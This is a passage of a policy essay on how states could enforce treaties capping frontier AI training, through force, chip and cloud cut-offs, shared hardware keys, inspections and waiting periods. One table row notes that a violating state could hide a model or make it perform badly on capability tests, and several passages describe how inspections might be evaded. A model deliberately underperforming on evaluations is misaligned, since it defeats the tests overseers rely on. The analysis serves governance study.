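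The earlier threats of force against Germany, Iraq and Syria suggest what else would matter.

| Condition | Earlier cases | MAIM | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | Clear in the Rhineland, where nobody attacked; vague in Syria | None agreed | Exact for training, vague for force |
| Who decides | Each government judged for itself in 1936 and 2003 | Any rival | Any member, with a review afterwards |
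| Means at hand | France had no small force ready; the United States had missiles and aircraft | Sabotage, cyberattacks and missiles | The same |
| Target's power to hit back | Overestimated in Germany, limited in Iraq and Syria | Nuclear, for the main targets | Nuclear for some, slight for most |
| Assurance for a state that stops | Syria received it in 2013; Iraq doubted it | Depends on inspections | The attack must end when the work ends |

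Both proposals let a government begin with a cyberattack, a limited first response of the kind France lacked in 1936. The draft treaty also gives a violating state a reason to stop, which Saddam Hussein thought he lacked. Neither proposal settles who must act, and the same uncertainty in 1936 gave every government an excuse to wait for another.

The greatest difference between past attacks on weapons programmes and the proposed attacks on AI projects is the strength of the target. Foreign governments have bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran over forbidden or suspected weapons, but none of the three had a nuclear weapon. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A threat to bomb a data centre is therefore more credible against a small country outside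 the treaty than against the United States or China, where most of the leading projects are.

An attack could also end the inspections that both proposals need, as happened in Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025. Parties to the draft treaty would have promised not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a government whose data centre had been destroyed could deny that the attack was justified and expel the inspectors.

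## Answers to broken AI limits short of force

Governments could also answer a broken AI limit by resuming development, cutting off the violator's computing or switching it off remotely, which would require hardware that does not yet exist. So far the United States and China have agreed on little more than talking. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The next round was due in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026), but neither government appears to have announced one. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"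 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

These arrangements do not restrain AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks (2026) therefore compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, rather than to arms control. Such a channel could still help after a suspected violation. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, and a government could ask about a suspicious data centre in the same way.

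Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, pointed out that the written statements released after the talks did not mention this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

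On 30 November, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same day, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, outlined American legislation that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Both proposals concern what companies should do, not how one state should respond to another's violation.

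The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It did not specify a response to the crossing of any particular line. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on the lines or how to enforce them.

### Resuming development

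The injured state could respond by training larger models itself. It would need no other country's help, and its AI companies would probably be glad to start, so the threat should be fairly credible. But like other matching measures, this response may leave the violator with a lead.

Suppose a state trains forbidden models for six months before anyone notices, and its rival then needs four months to restart. The violator now has a ten-month lead. If both advance at the same speed afterwards, the rival never catches up, and if better AI speeds up AI research, the rival falls further behind.

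The threat to resume development would also deter China more than the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If that lead held under an agreement and China made a net gain of ten months by cheating, it would end up only three months ahead. The same gain would put the United States 17 months ahead, so China's threat to resume development would do little to deter it.

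Even a short delay worries developers. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and, A News reports, cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Governments could shorten the delay by keeping staff, chips and training plans ready, much as the United States kept its Pacific test base ready after 1963. But a rival might mistake this readiness for preparation to cheat.

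Resuming development also harms the state that does it if larger models endanger everyone. Suppose a violation would leave the injured state 30 units worse off, and resuming would recover 20. If the state values a catastrophe at −1,000, resuming is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 2 percentage points. A government that signed the agreement because it feared catastrophe may well think the added risk is higher. Other states would then find its threat to resume harder to believe than the same threat from a government that thinks the danger is small.

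A milder response would raise the limit by one step. Finke already expects an agreement to relax its cap on training gradually as the dangers become better understood. Members could agree that if one of them exceeded the cap tenfold, the others could exceed it by as much. That would contain the race for a while, as the raised battleship limit did in 1938, but a state that wanted a higher cap could then get one by cheating.

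### Cutting off chips and cloud access

An American rule of November 2026 shows how a state might cut off another's computing. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips are going to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement applies worldwide and can cover chips already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to such companies. The threshold for a large amount is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

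Cutting off a violator's access to rented computing affects it sooner than banning chip sales to it, because chips it has already bought keep working. The size of the delay depends on how much of its computing the violator rents. Suppose a forbidden training run would take ten months using all the computing a state can reach. Losing its rented foreign computing on the first day would lengthen the run to 12.5 months if the state rents a fifth of the total, and to 50 months if it rents four-fifths.

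China is trying to depend less on American suppliers. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, while China developed its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was "probably many years behind". If so, American chips are still valuable to China, but the few orders suggest Beijing is willing to go without them. Miller found that the threat of American sanctions mostly deterred states that depended on the United States, which suggests that cutting off chips would deter China less as its own improved.

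The United States already restricts China's access to computing although China has broken no AI agreement, so the threat of a cut-off gives China little reason to keep one. To make a cut-off deter violations, the United States would have to offer computing to states that kept the agreement and reserve the right to stop. Renting out computing would work better than selling chips, because the United States could withdraw it later. Trump is moving away from such an offer. In November he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

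The threat is more useful against smaller countries. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule and could respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. This declared response is loose, because the department has said only that it "could" act. It might worry Malaysia or Thailand, which now need licences for advanced American chips, more than it would worry China.

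American law may also limit how quickly Washington could act. The Commerce Department used to advise that its export controls did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department appears to claim wider authority in its new rule, and that it had supported a bill to grant that authority. A violator might hope that a court would strike down the cut-off. Congress could remove the legal doubt by passing a statute, as it did for nuclear sanctions in the 1970s.

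If the United States broke the agreement, cutting it off would be much harder. Its companies design most of the leading chips but depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, and both governments rely on the United States for protection. China could restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. It announced sweeping controls in October 2025 and suspended them the next month under a truce with Washington. Such a cut-off would hurt the American economy but do little to stop a training run on chips already installed.

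### Shared keys

Some researchers have proposed that the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure. In Finke's description, any party could halt development by withholding its key. Each chip might, for example, need a 30-day digital permit signed by every party. After a violation, an injured state would refuse to sign the next permits, and the violator's chips would stop when their current ones expired.

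As with snapback, the response would begin unless the parties acted to prevent it. A violator could not avoid the response by waiting for the other states to lose interest, because it would need them to sign again every month.

The hardware is the main obstacle. The chips now in data centres were not built to require foreign permits, and a state that makes its own chips could leave the lock out or learn to remove it. Finke assumes states will not have shared keys and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. A lock would also have to distinguish between training a new model and running an existing one, because the same chips can do both. Otherwise a dispute over training could shut down AI services in hospitals and banks.

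Parties might also misuse their keys, perhaps to win a trade dispute. Suppose ten states hold keys and each has a 5 percent chance of misusing its key in a given year. If any one of them can stop the chips, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is about 40 percent. If three must refuse together, the chance falls to about 1 percent, but this assumes that states decide independently, which allies often do not. Requiring three refusals might also let a violator with enough friends escape a shutdown it deserved.

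### What inspectors could detect

How automatic a response can be depends on the evidence of a violation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps a training run at exactly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, but nobody can observe operations from outside a building. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to count them. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's own records. If a developer used 5 percent of the chips at a large site for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one chip used in that run. The method depends on the chips keeping reliable records and on inspectors knowing where the chips are.

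| Possible trigger | How others could notice it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the cap at a declared site | Chip records and random checks | A developer could falsify records or disguise training as ordinary use |
| An undeclared data centre | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales | Its purpose is unclear from outside, and small sites are easier to hide |
| A refused inspection | The inspectors report it at once | It does not prove that anyone has trained a forbidden model |
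| A model that is too capable | Tests on the model | A violator can hide the model or make it perform badly |

The last of these would work better with a cooperative developer than with a cheat. A News reports that OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of several benchmarks. Inspectors could calculate it only for models they were allowed to test.

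A refused inspection is much easier to establish, and the American cloud rule already uses something similar. If a data centre declines to provide information about its customers, its supplier "is presumed to know" of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An AI agreement could likewise treat refusal as a violation in itself, whether the state was hiding a forbidden run or protecting a commercial secret. But the agreement would have to protect genuine secrets well enough for a complying state to let inspectors in.

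The rule's numerical threshold would be less useful in a strict treaty. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 750 H100s would pass the draft treaty's cap in about 39 days, so a company could stay just under the American threshold and still do a forbidden run. However, the rule combines the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting the work among sites.

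Even a good test will produce many false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors screen 100 suspicious sites, two of which contain forbidden runs, using a test that flags 90 percent of violators and 10 percent of the rest. They will flag about 12 sites, and only about one in six of those will be a violator. If a second, independent test also flags a site, the chance of a violation rises to about 62 percent, and a third positive test raises it to about 94 percent. A single alarm could therefore reasonably trigger an automatic request for inspection, but automatic sanctions at that stage would be reckless.

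### How long to wait

Finke recommends letting a state leave an AI agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. He based the figure on how quickly data centres can be built. Citing Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, he writes that the fastest planned construction time for a data centre using a gigawatt of power is 12 months, but that one leading facility took only about four. The notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips and is starting to build.

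A four-month notice period would be short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 agreements. But Finke did not design it as a response to cheating by a member, and it would be far too slow for that, because a member may already have the building and the chips.

The figures below show how far such a member could exceed the draft treaty's cap while others waited, again assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100.

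| Waiting period | Multiple of the cap with 10,000 chips | Multiple of the cap with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, as in snapback | 10 | 104 |
| 60 days, as in the American ultimatum over the INF Treaty | 21 | 207 |
| 90 days, the transition period in the American cloud rule | 31 | 311 |
| 120 days, roughly Finke's notice period | 41 | 415 |

Shortening the wait helps, but even 30 days is long if the chips keep running. A freeze on their use during the inquiry would help more. If 100,000 chips stop within five days, they can perform only about 17 times the permitted number of operations, however long the inquiry lasts.

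An agreement could also impose a delay after training. Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Applying the same rule to the agreement's members would give inspectors longer to find a forbidden model before it did the most damage, though a state that had already broken the cap might ignore the waiting period too.

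A withdrawal clause creates a further difficulty because a state that gives four months' notice can build data centres and prepare its staff while obeying the cap, then start training on the day it leaves. A response triggered only by a violation would not begin, since the state would have violated nothing. Finke leaves open what members should do about a withdrawal they consider improper, and would drop the clause if no outside country could catch up. If the clause stays, the members should agree in advance how to respond when a state gives notice.

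Finke also recommends that the agreement end after five years unless the members accept conditions for relaxing it or extend it for two more. As that date approaches, a violator has less to lose if others abandon the agreement in response. He notes that developers who expect it to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare, and the limits might have to cover those preparations.

### An undeclared training run

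Suppose the members of a treaty accept the cap of 10²⁴ operations and must declare all large groups of chips. No existing agreement contains these rules. State B secretly starts a 90-day training run on 20,000 H100s, and the run passes the cap after about 35 hours. State A notices an undeclared building that uses about 30 megawatts of electricity.

| Day | What happens | Who decides | What follows if nobody acts |
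|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A sees the building | A chooses whether to ask about it | The run continues |
| 22 | A asks B privately and informs the inspectors | B chooses whether to stop the chips and admit inspectors | After five days, silence counts as refusal |
| 27 | B has refused | Members may vote to hold back sanctions | They stop selling chips and renting computing to B |
| 34 | B stops the run and admits inspectors | Inspectors judge what B was doing | The sanctions continue |
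| 48 | Inspectors report a violation | Members have ten days to vote to reject the finding | The finding stands, and B must put the chips in monitored storage |
| 58 | The finding is final | Members choose whether to raise their own caps | The caps stay where they are |
| 420 | B has met the terms for a year | Inspectors certify this, and members may vote to object | The sanctions end |

A's decision on day 20 is the only one that no rule can make automatic. A may prefer to keep watching, because asking would reveal how it found the building. By then the run is already 14 times over the cap. The treaty could let inspectors open an inquiry themselves if they noticed the site first.

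B's refusal on day 27 brings sanctions without proof that it has trained anything. That is defensible because B can avoid them by letting inspectors in. If the building contained a cryptocurrency business, B would lose a few days of the business's income. If B had failed to declare an ordinary commercial data centre, it could register the site and accept an extra inspection. If a company had started the run without the government's knowledge, the government could escape most of the penalty by stopping the run.

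If B gives in on day 34, its run is about 24 times over the cap but has not finished. B might not give in, though, because its own chips still work under sanctions and it needs only eight more weeks. It may finish the run if it expects the sanctions to end soon, as India and Pakistan perhaps expected when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The members should therefore lift the sanctions only when B has given up the model and the chips, even if the run has already ended. If B is willing to bear sanctions for that long, nothing in the table will stop it from finishing the run.

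Even after B gives up the chips, it may keep a hidden copy of the partly trained model. Inspectors could make such a copy less useful by checking B's remaining data centres more often and reducing the computing B may use without supervision. B would still have the knowledge it gained from the run, and the other members would have to decide whether to accept that or raise their own caps.
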